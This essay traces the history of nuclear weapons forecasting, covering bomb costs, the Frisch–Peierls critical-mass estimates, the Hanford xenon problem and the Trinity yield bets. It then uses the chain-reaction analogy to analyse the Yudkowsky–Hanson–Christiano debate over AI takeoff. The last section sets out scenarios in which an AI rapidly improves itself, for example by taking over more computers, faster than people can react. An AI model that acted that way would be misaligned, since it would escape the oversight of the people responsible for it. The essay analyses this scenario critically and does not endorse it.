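The price of TNT is also doubtful. AI Impacts took it from congressional hearings on a 1918 spending bill, a generation before the bomb, but adjusted it for inflation as a 1920 price. Adjusted from 1918 instead, it would be nearly $14,000 a ton, even closer to the bomb's marginal cost. The figure also leaves out the casing, fuse and assembly of a conventional bomb.

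AI Impacts has no long series of prices, so it cannot measure a discontinuity in cost. But these figures are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of thousands, even if they are wrong by a factor of five or ten. Energy per dollar did not jump nearly as much in 1945 as energy per kilogram did.

Grace (2015) considers two theories of the jump in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* One is that people start a project as soon as it becomes worth the money, so a new technology may suddenly perform much better, but it is rarely much better value right away. The bomb's costs fit this theory, but a few years before it was built, most physicists didn't think it possible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. Her other theory is that progress is smoother on measures that people care about more, because they search harder for small improvements. She thinks that governments cared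 more about explosive power per dollar than per kilogram.

In her post on the causes of the jump, Grace also suggests that the bomb might have been a bargain if the United States had built it slowly. Because of the war, the government paid extra to get it sooner and was willing to keep paying until the bomb was only about as good value as older weapons. On this view, the similar costs reflect both the physics of the bomb and how much the government was willing to spend on speed.

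### Damage to a city

Energy is a poor measure of destruction because a single large explosion wastes much of its energy on things it has already destroyed. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) puts the atomic bomb's energy at 20,000 tons of TNT, but says that 800 to 900 tons in smaller, well-spaced charges would do as much blast damage.

The usual rule for scaling explosions gives a similar answer. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so the damaged area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds. The 20,000-ton bomb therefore wrecked about as much ground as 737 one-ton charges would have (20,000^(2/3) ≈ 737). Wrecking the same area with two-ton charges would have taken about 930 tons of explosive.

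At AI Impacts' prices, 850 tons of TNT would cost about $9 million, compared with $335 million for the atomic bomb. Considering only explosives and blast damage, the first atomic bombs cost nearly forty times as much as TNT for the same area of damage.

The atomic bomb also killed by heat and radiation, started fires, and needed only one aircraft to carry it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the government's study of the effects of bombing, took more of this into account. It estimated that causing the damage and casualties of Hiroshima with conventional bombs would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons, more than half of it incendiaries. Nagasaki would have taken 125 bombers and 1,200 tons. By this estimate, the atomic bombs were about 430 and 230 times as destructive as conventional bombs of the same weight. These multiples are much smaller than 4,500, but still a very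 large jump.

The United States could already send that many bombers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Hitting Home*, a history of the air campaign against Japan, describes raids by 500 planes. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) states that 160,800 tons of bombs were dropped on Japan's home islands. By the Survey's estimates, the two atomic bombs did as much damage as about 3,300 tons of conventional bombs, or 2 percent of that total.

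Brodie (1946) draws the same distinction in *Implications for Military Policy*, an early essay on nuclear strategy. He writes that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city as effectively as an atomic bomb, so the essential change was that the bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time".

### Christiano's estimate, and the objections to it

Christiano compares the cost per death of atomic bombing and firebombing. He takes a figure of about $10,000 per death for firebombing from a thesis, and assumes about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. He concludes that the wartime bombs were about as cost-effective as firebombing, even including the whole cost of the Manhattan Project. By 1950, when the stockpile held more than 100 weapons, he thinks atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper.

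The wartime half of this comparison depends heavily on the death toll. In 1947 the War Department counted 105,000 to 120,000 killed in the two cities together, little more than half the number Christiano assumes. Later estimates, which include people who died of their injuries, run from about 150,000 to well over 200,000 and fit his assumption better. The result is still rough, but it suggests the atomic bomb had no great cost advantage in 1945.

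Overall, he estimates that nuclear weapons took about four years to build and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives. He compares this with an economy that took about twenty years to double. By his measure, the change was very fast but still took several years. He posted the estimate to find out what was wrong with it, and readers raised several objections.

One reader thought cost was the wrong measure because it treats a bombing campaign and a single mission as interchangeable. One long-range bomber that got through with an atomic bomb could cripple a city. The reader proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead, which is close to Brodie's point. The Strategic Bombing Survey's figures support this objection, since each atomic bomb replaced more than a hundred bomber loads.

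Other readers thought even Christiano's estimate overstated how useful the early bombs were. The bomber had to reach its target, and the B-29 was slower than the jet fighters that came into service after the war. One commenter argued that a single plane could cripple a city in 1945 only because nobody was watching for it. The Survey's estimate also assumed conditions like those at the time of the attacks. Against a strong air defence, an attacker would have needed to send many more aircraft, even if only one carried an atomic bomb. Brodie thought this problem less serious, because the war had shown that even an inferior air force can usually get through if it accepts heavy losses.

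The stockpile was also small. According to one commenter, the United States had barely a dozen atomic bombs in 1948, and most were unusable for lack of maintenance. Another replied that this reflected a decision not to use them, and that a country still at war would have kept building and maintaining bombs. That may be true, but the force the United States actually had in 1948 could not have repeated the conventional campaign against Japan.

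Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the US Army Air Forces, believed that B-29s with atomic bombs could have done everything they did to Japan in one day, with $200 million worth of bombs, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. The B-29s dropped 147,000 tons of bombs on the home islands. By the Survey's estimates, matching that would have taken between 70 and 120 atomic bombs, but at Sweeney's price, $200 million would have bought eight. Arnold must have been assuming a price of two or three million dollars each, so he was describing a cheap and plentiful weapon that the United States did not yet have.

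The size of the jump therefore depends on what one divides by:

| Measure | First atomic bombs compared with conventional explosives |
| --- | --- |
| Energy per kilogram | About 4,500 times as much |
| Damage to a city per kilogram of bomb | About 230 to 430 times as much |
| Damage to a city per bomber reaching it | About 125 to 220 times as much |
| Energy per dollar, marginal cost | About 0.6 times as much |
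| Energy per dollar, development included | About 0.1 times as much |
| Deaths per dollar, development included | About equal in 1945 and ten times as many by 1950, on Christiano's estimates |

The bomb brought a sudden jump in measures per kilogram and per aircraft, but not in any measure per dollar. A forecast that extended the trend in energy per kilogram would have been wrong by a factor of about 2,500 in 1945. If it had instead extended the trend in the cost of bombing cities, it would have been off by little that year, but by a factor of about ten by 1950.

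## What physicists predicted before the bomb, and what they got wrong

Physicists could not have predicted the bomb from the record of past explosives, but they had other grounds for a forecast. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy estimated that a radioactive substance gives out, over its whole life, at least twenty thousand times and perhaps a million times the energy of any chemical change. The higher figure was about right. A radium atom releases nearly 5 million eV when it decays, while a chemical reaction releases a few eV.

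Nobody could do much with this energy, because half of any sample of radium takes 1,600 years to decay and physicists could not speed up the decay with heat or chemicals. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914, but he had to invent how they worked.

### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

Thirty years later, Rutherford thought the energy would stay out of reach. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he opened a discussion of atomic transmutation at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. In *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian two days later, he says that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing "the mighty energy of nature" to be moonshine. Fuller versions of the remark, unlike the wire report, limit it to the means and knowledge available at the time.

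He was right about the experiments he had in mind, in which physicists split light nuclei by firing protons at them. Nuclei repel protons, and most of the protons lost their energy to the surrounding electrons without hitting a nucleus, so the experimenters put in far more energy than they got out.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, read about the speech in The Times the next day, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013). That afternoon he thought of a way round the problem. Nuclei don't repel neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the process would sustain itself without a machine.

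Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he favoured the wrong element, beryllium. The atomic weights then in use made a beryllium nucleus seem slightly heavier than the pieces a neutron would break it into, so breaking it should have released energy. According to a recollection of Szilard on Web of Stories, these inaccurate weights caused his mistake. Breaking up beryllium actually takes energy, so it can't sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later tried indium, which doesn't work either.

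In 1933 Szilard could state the condition for a chain reaction, but he had no evidence that any element met it. Some elements failed, and thirty subcritical piles were built before the concept worked in Chicago in December 1942, so the American Nuclear Society is too generous when it writes that it worked the first time anyone tried it.

### Fission and the measurements of 1939

Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium with neutrons since 1934, but they mistook the fragments for new elements heavier than uranium. Nobody corrected the mistake until more than four years later, when Hahn and Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons.

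Lise Meitner, Hahn's former colleague, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated the energy of fission in two ways over Christmas 1938. First they worked out that electrical repulsion would drive the fragments apart with about 200 million eV. Together, the fragments are lighter than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, which by E = mc² is also equivalent to about 200 million eV.

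The figure has barely changed since. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) uses 188 million eV for the fission of a plutonium nucleus, which excludes the energy the fragments release later as they decay. So within days of learning about fission, two physicists without a laboratory had estimated its energy release to within about 10 percent.

Physicists could not calculate the number of neutrons per fission in the same way, and the groups that measured it in the spring of 1939 disagreed. The Paris group found about 3.5, and the two Columbia groups found about 2. The modern value is about 2.4 for fission caused by slow neutrons. Any of these numbers was enough for a chain reaction, provided not too many neutrons were lost without causing another fission.

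The Danish physicist Niels Bohr explained much of this waste of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which are isotopes, forms of the element that differ only in their number of neutrons. In 1939 Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler argued that slow neutrons split only uranium-235. Absorbing any neutron gives uranium-235 enough energy to split, but uranium-238 splits only if the neutron arrives with about a million eV of kinetic energy. Below that energy, uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting or scatters them.

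Both predictions were correct. Early in 1940 John Dunning at Columbia tested a tiny sample of separated uranium-235 and confirmed that slow neutrons split it. By 1943 physicists in Wisconsin had found that uranium-238 starts to split at a neutron energy of 1.0 million eV, according to Mark Chadwick's history *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

The same theory also let physicists predict how an element that nobody had yet made would behave. If uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns in two steps into element 94, now called plutonium. Physicists in the United States, Britain and Germany saw that it should split at least as easily as uranium-235. In December 1940, the month chemists at Berkeley first produced plutonium, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather wrote in Cambridge that its critical radius would probably be considerably smaller than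 uranium-235's. The critical masses now accepted are about 10 kilograms for plutonium and 46 for uranium-235.

### Early doubts

The physicists who understood fission best were often the most doubtful about a bomb. In April 1939 Bohr, Wheeler and others concluded that making one was not possible. Bohr's theory implied that a bomb would need separated uranium-235, and he said, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Fermi, by Szilard's account, thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he put at about ten percent. Henry Tizard, who advised the British government on air defence, put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1.

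According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, after the measurements at Columbia in the spring of 1940, physicists had not definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible and were even further from disproving it. In Britain, a committee under the physicist George Thomson had tested uranium with graphite, got discouraging results, and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Chicago pile later sustained a chain reaction with purer graphite.

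Bohr's doubt was more about industry than physics, and he was roughly right about the scale of the work required. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. But he wrongly assumed that no country would make the effort.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham, derived a formula for the critical size of a block of uranium. For natural uranium it gave a mass of several tons, and he concluded that his paper had nothing to do with weapons. In February 1940 he showed the work to Frisch, who by then was also in Birmingham. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Frisch came back a few days later and asked what would happen if they used only uranium-235.

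Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, answered the question in a few steps. They started from the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. It depends on how many nuclei there are in each cubic centimetre, n, and on the cross-section, σ, which is the target area that each nucleus presents to a neutron:

mean free path = 1/(nσ).

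They assumed a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns) and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre. These values gave a mean free path of 2.6 centimetres.

A neutron's mean free path is the average distance it travels before hitting a nucleus. Most neutrons escape from a sphere much smaller than this, while nearly all hit a nucleus in a much larger one. Frisch and Peierls assumed that every hit causes a fission and that every fission releases 2.3 neutrons, so the reaction sustains itself if about 43 percent of the neutrons hit a nucleus before they escape. They calculated that this happens at a radius of 0.8 times the mean free path, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere that size is about as big as a golf ball and would weigh 600 grams. They suggested using about a kilogram for a bomb.

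The critical mass of pure uranium-235 is really about 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times their figure. The error is so large because the radius is proportional to the mean free path, and the mass depends on the cube of the radius:

critical mass ∝ ρr³ ∝ 1/(ρ²σ³),

where ρ is the density. Anyone who doubles the cross-section therefore makes the calculated critical mass eight times smaller. Frisch and Peierls used 10 barns, and the modern value for fission by fast neutrons is about 1.2.

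By the inverse cube, this should have made their answer about 500 times too small, but it was only eighty times too small. Other errors in the opposite direction account for most of the difference. Uranium metal is denser than they thought, and they assumed that a neutron flies in a straight line until it splits a nucleus. In uranium-235, a fast neutron would travel about 17 centimetres on average before causing a fission, but only about 4 before a collision deflected or absorbed it. These deflections keep neutrons inside for longer, so a smaller sphere is enough to sustain a chain reaction. Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, used a formula in 1943 in which the critical mass depends on two cross-sections, one for fission and one for collisions in general. Apart from a correction, the mass varies with each to the power −3/2, so the inverse cube applies when both change in the same proportion.

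Frisch had taken his 10 barns from a measurement in Paris of all neutron collisions in natural uranium, not just those that cause fission. He later called the figure vastly optimistic. Better evidence was already in print in Bohr and Wheeler's paper, which included a measurement by Merle Tuve in Washington that implied a fission cross-section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. James Chadwick noticed the conflict but suspected that Tuve's value was too low, because it was much smaller than the width of the nucleus would suggest. The true value lay between the two. Because critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, the two values available in early 1940 implied critical masses that differed by a factor of more than 15,000.

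*The atomic bomb*, a history from 2026, still credits Frisch and Peierls with showing that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. They did conclude this, but the true figure was 46 kilograms. Their more important conclusion, that an aircraft could carry a uranium bomb, was still correct, because an aircraft can carry 46 kilograms almost as easily as one. If the true figure had been another eighty times larger, nearly four tonnes, nobody could have separated enough uranium-235 during the war.

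Peierls said afterwards that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached similar answers, and that he and Frisch were unusual only in asking the questions.

### Five years of corrections

The British government responded to the memorandum by setting up a committee, code-named MAUD, to find out whether a bomb was feasible. New measurements at Birmingham and Liverpool soon lowered the estimate of the fission cross-section to about 2 barns. The table shows how estimates of the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 changed, as Mark Chadwick reports them.

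| Estimate | Kilograms |
| --- | --- |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 0.6 |
| MAUD committee, summer 1941 | 9 ("most likely") to 43 ("pessimistic") |
| US National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 |
| Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer, early 1942 | 5 |
| Richard Tolman, March 1943 | 15 to 45 |
| Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, April 1943 | 60 |
| Modern value | 46 |

Later estimates were not always more accurate. Breit and Oppenheimer's 5 kilograms was further off than MAUD's figure from the year before. The American range of 2 to 100 kilograms was the only estimate before 1943 that included the right answer, but its ends differed by a factor of fifty, a very large difference for anyone planning a factory.

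The good estimates of 1943 were also partly luck. Each fission uses up one neutron, so its contribution to the chain reaction is the number of neutrons it releases minus one. The critical mass depends largely on this surplus multiplied by the fission cross-section. For plutonium, Oppenheimer used a cross-section of 3 barns and 2.2 neutrons per fission. The modern values are 1.93 and 3.09. His cross-section was much too high and his neutron count much too low, but the errors nearly cancelled, giving a product of 3.6 instead of 4.0. Something similar happened with uranium. Los Alamos could not check these calculations directly until late 1944 and 1945, when enough material arrived to build nearly critical spheres.

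German physicists with much the same theory never settled on a figure for the critical mass. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) describes how Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, gave values from 10 kilograms to several tons on different occasions. A German army report from 1942, which historians think drew on his work, put it at 10 to 100 kilograms. But when Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe it, because he couldn't imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235.

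### The race that sets the yield

The critical mass alone isn't enough to predict how powerful an explosion will be. Once a piece of uranium is well above critical, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, and the fissions they cause heat the metal. The metal expands, its nuclei move further apart, and more neutrons escape. Soon k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, falls below one and the reaction dies out. The yield depends on how many nuclei split before that happens.

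Frisch and Peierls estimated that the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of e every 4 billionths of a second. At that rate, a chain reaction started by a single neutron could split a kilogram of uranium in about 56 such steps, or less than a quarter of a millionth of a second. Because the growth is exponential, 99 percent of the energy would come in the last 20 billionths of a second. A reaction that stops five steps early releases less than a hundredth as much energy. This makes yields much harder to predict than critical masses.

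A slow-neutron bomb would be feeble for the same reason. Frisch and Peierls estimated that each step of the chain reaction would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second, 25,000 times as long as with fast neutrons, so the uranium would blow itself apart before many nuclei had split.

For a sphere of 4.7 kilograms, Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a tenth of the uranium would split, with a yield of about 10,000 tons of TNT. Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, point out that this estimate is within a factor of about two of the yields of both bombs used in 1945. Lestone and Rosen also found that many printed copies of the memorandum give a yield a hundred times too high because of a copying error.

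The two figures agree because two errors largely cancelled. Frisch and Peierls had assumed far too little uranium and far too high an efficiency. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, fourteen times as much as the sphere in their calculation, and little more than 1 percent of it split.

The MAUD Committee made a worse forecast despite having better data. The *MAUD report* of July 1941 says the committee started "with more skepticism than belief" but now expected a bomb with 25 pounds of active material to do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about eight times as much energy as that.

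### Two surprises in 1944

By 1944 the Manhattan Project was building reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. The first started up in late September. It ran for some hours at a higher power than any earlier reactor had reached, then began to lose power for no apparent reason and shut down. Several hours later it started to recover.

Wheeler and his colleagues worked out the cause from the timing. Fission commonly produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about seven hours. Xenon-135 is more than 4,000 times as likely to absorb a slow neutron as uranium-235 is to be split by one. As the xenon built up, it pushed k below one and stopped the reaction. The xenon then decayed, with a half-life of about nine hours, until k rose again and the reaction resumed.

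Physicists had considered that some fission product might absorb neutrons, but nobody knew that one of them did so this strongly. Chicago Pile-1 could not have shown this, because the amount of xenon depends on the power, and a pile running at half a watt makes almost none. The theory of the pile was correct and the measurements of k had been accurate, but k changed once the reactor ran at full scale.

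The physicists had asked for 1,500 uranium channels, but engineers at Du Pont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had left room for 2,004 in case of trouble. Filling the extra channels raised k enough to overcome the xenon. If Du Pont had built only the 1,500, it would have had to rebuild the reactor, which would have delayed the project.

The other surprise came from plutonium. Los Alamos had planned to use it in the same kind of bomb as uranium, in which a gun fires one piece into another. Frisch and Peierls had warned that a stray neutron could start the reaction while the pieces were still coming together, wasting most of the energy. The early samples of plutonium, made with a cyclotron, gave off few enough neutrons for a gun to work.

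Plutonium from a reactor also contains plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a second neutron without splitting. Plutonium-240 often splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured this effect in the spring and summer of 1944 and found it far too strong for a gun design. In July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, which brings the material together much faster but was much harder to develop. Physicists had understood the danger of stray neutrons since 1940, but they had lacked a measured rate of spontaneous splitting for reactor plutonium, which had barely existed.

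### The bets on Trinity

The laboratory was so confident in the gun-type uranium bomb that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without testing it first. The plutonium bomb needed a test, called Trinity, which took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Before the test, physicists at Los Alamos each put a dollar into a betting pool on the yield. The table compares the best-known bets with the later measurements.

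| Bet or measurement | Tons of TNT |
| --- | --- |
| Norman Ramsey's bet | 0 |
| Oppenheimer's bet | 300 |
| George Kistiakowsky's bet | 1,400 |
| Hans Bethe's bet | 8,000 |
| I. I. Rabi's bet | 18,000 |
| Edward Teller's bet | 45,000 |
| Fermi's estimate on the day | 10,000 |
| First chemical analysis of the debris | about 18,000 |
| Later official figure | 21,000 |
| Los Alamos reanalysis, 2021 | 24,800, give or take 2,000 |

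Even leaving out Ramsey's zero, the highest bet was 150 times the lowest. Bethe led the theoretical division, so his bet is probably the closest to the laboratory's calculations, and it was about a third of the yield now thought most accurate. Rabi won, but he had arrived late and taken one of the few numbers left. The bets are an imperfect test of the theory, since people may have wanted a number nobody else had, and a low bet could reflect doubt about the implosion mechanism as much as about the nuclear physics. But they show that people who had worked on the bomb for two years still thought a partial failure quite possible.

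Measuring the yield was also hard. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated the yield from how far they moved. *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) puts his estimate at about 40 percent of the modern value and treats it as a lower bound. His estimate was enough to show that the test had succeeded.

The chemists compared the amount of leftover plutonium in the debris with the amount of fission products to work out what fraction of the plutonium had split. Their results differed by about 20 percent between samples. The official figure of 21,000 tons came from a later reassessment that relied partly on tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, according to Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*. Selby and colleagues made a new estimate using glass that the explosion had formed from desert sand. The useful fission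 products had long since decayed, but they had left slight excesses of certain stable forms of molybdenum in the glass. Selby and colleagues measured these excesses in thirteen samples and calculated a yield of 24,800 tons, which means Rabi would still have won the betting pool.

Norman and colleagues estimated only 9,100 tons, give or take 4,500, from four samples bought from a mineral dealer. This doesn't overturn the higher figures. They attribute their result to the plutonium core alone and accept about 21,000 tons for the whole explosion, of which nearly a third came from the natural uranium around the core. They also relied on caesium and assumed that the same share of it and of plutonium ended up in the glass. Caesium evaporates more easily than plutonium, so this assumption makes the yield look too low, as they acknowledge.

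### The date, and why some forecasts were better than others

The MAUD committee thought a bomb could be ready in about two years, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, but it took four. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) expected bombs in three or four years if the country made every possible effort, and the first one exploded after three years and eight months. At the end of December 1944, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told the army's chief of staff that the first uranium bomb should be ready around 1 August 1945 with a yield of about 10,000 tons. He was right about the date almost to the day, and the yield he predicted was about two-thirds of the actual one. When he made the forecast, the factories were already running, so he could base it on how much uranium-235 they produced.

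The American forecast of 1941 was right partly because its condition was met. The committee could not have worked out from physics how much the government would spend on the project. Without the war, the bomb might not have arrived until 1955, even with the same physics.

The early forecasts that proved correct needed little information. Meitner and Frisch could calculate the energy of fission from charges and masses that physicists already knew, and a 10 percent error in those would have changed the answer by only about 10 percent. Physicists could tell almost as easily whether any mass of uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction. Fission had to release more than one neutron on average, and fast neutrons had to split the nucleus often enough instead of being absorbed. A rough measurement was enough to show that a chain reaction was possible.

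The critical mass was harder to predict because an error in the cross-section can be cubed in the calculation, and the yield was harder still because it depends on when an exponential process stops. A committee in 1941 could reasonably be almost certain that a bomb would work while being unsure of its critical mass by a factor of fifty. James Chadwick put the chance of an explosive reaction at 99 percent, given pure uranium-235, and the American committee said its conclusion was as sure as any untested prediction from theory and experiment could be.

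Xenon and plutonium-240 caused a different kind of error. The physicists' formulas had no term for either, so more precise values of the known constants would not have revealed them. The physicists found the xenon by running a large reactor and the plutonium-240 by testing plutonium made in a reactor. Even after another decade of experience with such calculations, designers overlooked a nuclear reaction that made the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test far more powerful than they expected.

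## How the comparison is used in the debate over AI

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published five years after the first atomic bombs, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing compared minds to piles of uranium. He was answering an old objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine responds briefly to an idea from outside and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. A pile below critical size responds the same way to a stray neutron, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing wondered whether minds and machines could also go critical.

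Alan Turing thought the comparison held for human minds. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he describes most of them as subcritical, because an idea presented to them produces less than one new idea on average. A few are supercritical, and a single idea can lead them to a whole theory. He left open whether anyone could build a supercritical machine.

Turing's supercritical mind has more and more ideas without getting any cleverer. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, added growth in intelligence to the picture in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage in full. Good imagines an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence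 explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because he doesn't show how large the improvements would be. If each improvement made possible another half its size, the machine would keep improving forever but never gain more than twice the first improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky also quotes, pointed out that Good must assume that an increase in intelligence among systems of a certain kind allows an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

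### How Yudkowsky uses the pile

Yudkowsky used the pile in an essay of about 2006 and again in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on this and later debates, Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in anything from a few hours to a few years.

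In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, his 2008 essay on the pile, Yudkowsky distinguishes several ways steady effort can produce sudden results. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one, as farming led to trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a range of problems easier to solve. A cycle feeds the output of a repeatable process back into its input, and the pile is his example of one. He calls the comparison with self-improving AI inexact and leaves the reader to work it out.

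In 2013 he worked out more of it himself. He described three scenarios, which differ in how much further ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve itself:

| Scenario | Counterpart of k | Argument for it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fizzle | Below one | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power | AI never becomes worth using for most skilled work, and life goes on much as before |
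| Combustion | Slightly above one | The world economy has long grown exponentially, and any single AI would be a small part of it | Economic growth speeds up gradually |
| Explosion | Well above one, with fast feedback | Human ancestors became much more capable without exponentially more evolution, and AI could also redesign its own "brain" | AI improves itself faster than people can react |

In the fizzle scenario, an AI's returns grow only with the logarithm of its effort. Suppose it puts a million units of work into improving itself and gets back the base-ten logarithm, 6 units. If it also reinvests those 6 units, its return rises only to 6.0000026. Yudkowsky attributes the combustion scenario roughly to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year, though Hanson hadn't confirmed that this was a fair account of his view.

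Yudkowsky applies the distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons to the explosion. A "prompt critical" AI could reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. The speed of reinvestment matters as much as the value of k. Chicago Pile-1 doubled its neutrons every minute or two at k = 1.0006 only because each generation lasted about a tenth of a second or less. If each round of AI improvement took six months, the same k would mean doubling every 578 years.

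Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that he uses the nuclear pile only as a simple process to start from, and that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent.

### The argument in steps

Put together, Good's loop and Yudkowsky's threshold give an argument like this:

1. Improving AI is intellectual work, and AI can do some of it.
2. Better AI does this work better, so one improvement can lead to others.
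3. As AI gets better, the average number of further improvements that each one leads to rises, and eventually passes one.
4. A process that feeds itself changes its behaviour sharply when this number passes one, even if everything that goes into it changes smoothly.
5. The rounds of improvement are so fast, and the gains stay so large, that AI goes far beyond human ability before people can react.
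6. So AI will make a sudden leap.

The pile is good evidence for step 4, that a smooth change in inputs can produce an abrupt change in outputs. This modest form of the comparison refutes the view that 57 layers must behave much like 56, but Hanson hadn't claimed anything like that. A commenter on the 2008 essay couldn't see that the story established anything Hanson would have disputed, and asked Yudkowsky exactly where Hanson's reasoning had gone wrong.

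In its strong form, the comparison is used to claim that AI will make a sudden leap. This claim also requires that each improvement to AI lead, on average, to more than one further improvement, and that the improvements come too quickly for people to keep up. Physicists established the corresponding facts about uranium by measuring neutrons, but their findings about uranium can't show whether these conditions hold for AI.

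People also use the pile to make a point about safety that depends less on how closely AI resembles uranium. They argue that Fermi's experiment was safe because he understood his pile, and that AI developers don't understand AI.

### The pile that was almost critical

In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that AI's effects would build up over years. He predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it.

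Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean five days instead of five years. He said an almost critical pile existed before a critical one, but only an hour before. He added that a pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves hugely differently from one with a factor of 1.001.

In reply, Christiano considered the speed of AI research as a whole, with people and AI working together. At some point AI will double the field's speed, and the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason why it would be doubling its ability every ten seconds by then. He argued that if one system could run away in a day, a system that could run away in a month should have existed years earlier and would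 have run away first.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. But he told Yudkowsky that he thought models in which AI crosses a multiplication factor of one were "bonkers".

The comparison of 0.999 with 1.001 supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. At 1.001, doubling takes about 693 rounds, or nearly two years if each round takes a day. A sudden leap in AI would require a factor well above one or very short rounds. The pile's effects were also slow to arrive. It crossed the threshold in an afternoon, but Fermi stopped it at half a watt, and the first industrial-scale reactor started up nearly two years later.

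The physicists also had much more than an hour's warning, because they had spent over a year measuring k in subcritical piles. Yudkowsky accepts that people will always be able to look back and find some measure of AI that rose smoothly, but he argues that they won't know beforehand which value of that measure matters.

A commenter quoted on Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 more or less continued the existing trend on a standard test of predicting text, but no one could tell from the trend at what score a model would become useful. Fermi's plot was more helpful because he knew from theory that the pile would go critical when the corrected inverse count reached zero, whereas a chart of AI test scores has no such known end point.

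Christiano answered that he was happy to make predictions about things people plainly care about, such as how much money AI earns or how many jobs it does. He asked Yudkowsky to propose a better measure if he had one. Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back AI's economic effects, so he thought a system capable of ending the world could arrive before any earlier system had transformed the economy. His view is very hard to test because, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, both men expect steady growth until the point when Yudkowsky expects everyone to suddenly die.

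### Which side was more like Fermi

One of the 2008 commenters used the story of the pile to argue against Yudkowsky. Fermi had used a powerful theory to make a confident prediction. In the debate over AI, the commenter wrote, Hanson was the one who claimed to have a well-established body of theory, and he concluded from it that Yudkowsky's scenario was unlikely. The commenter compared Yudkowsky to someone warning Fermi that an unforeseen event between layers 32 and 33 might upset his calculations, without pointing out any mistake in them.

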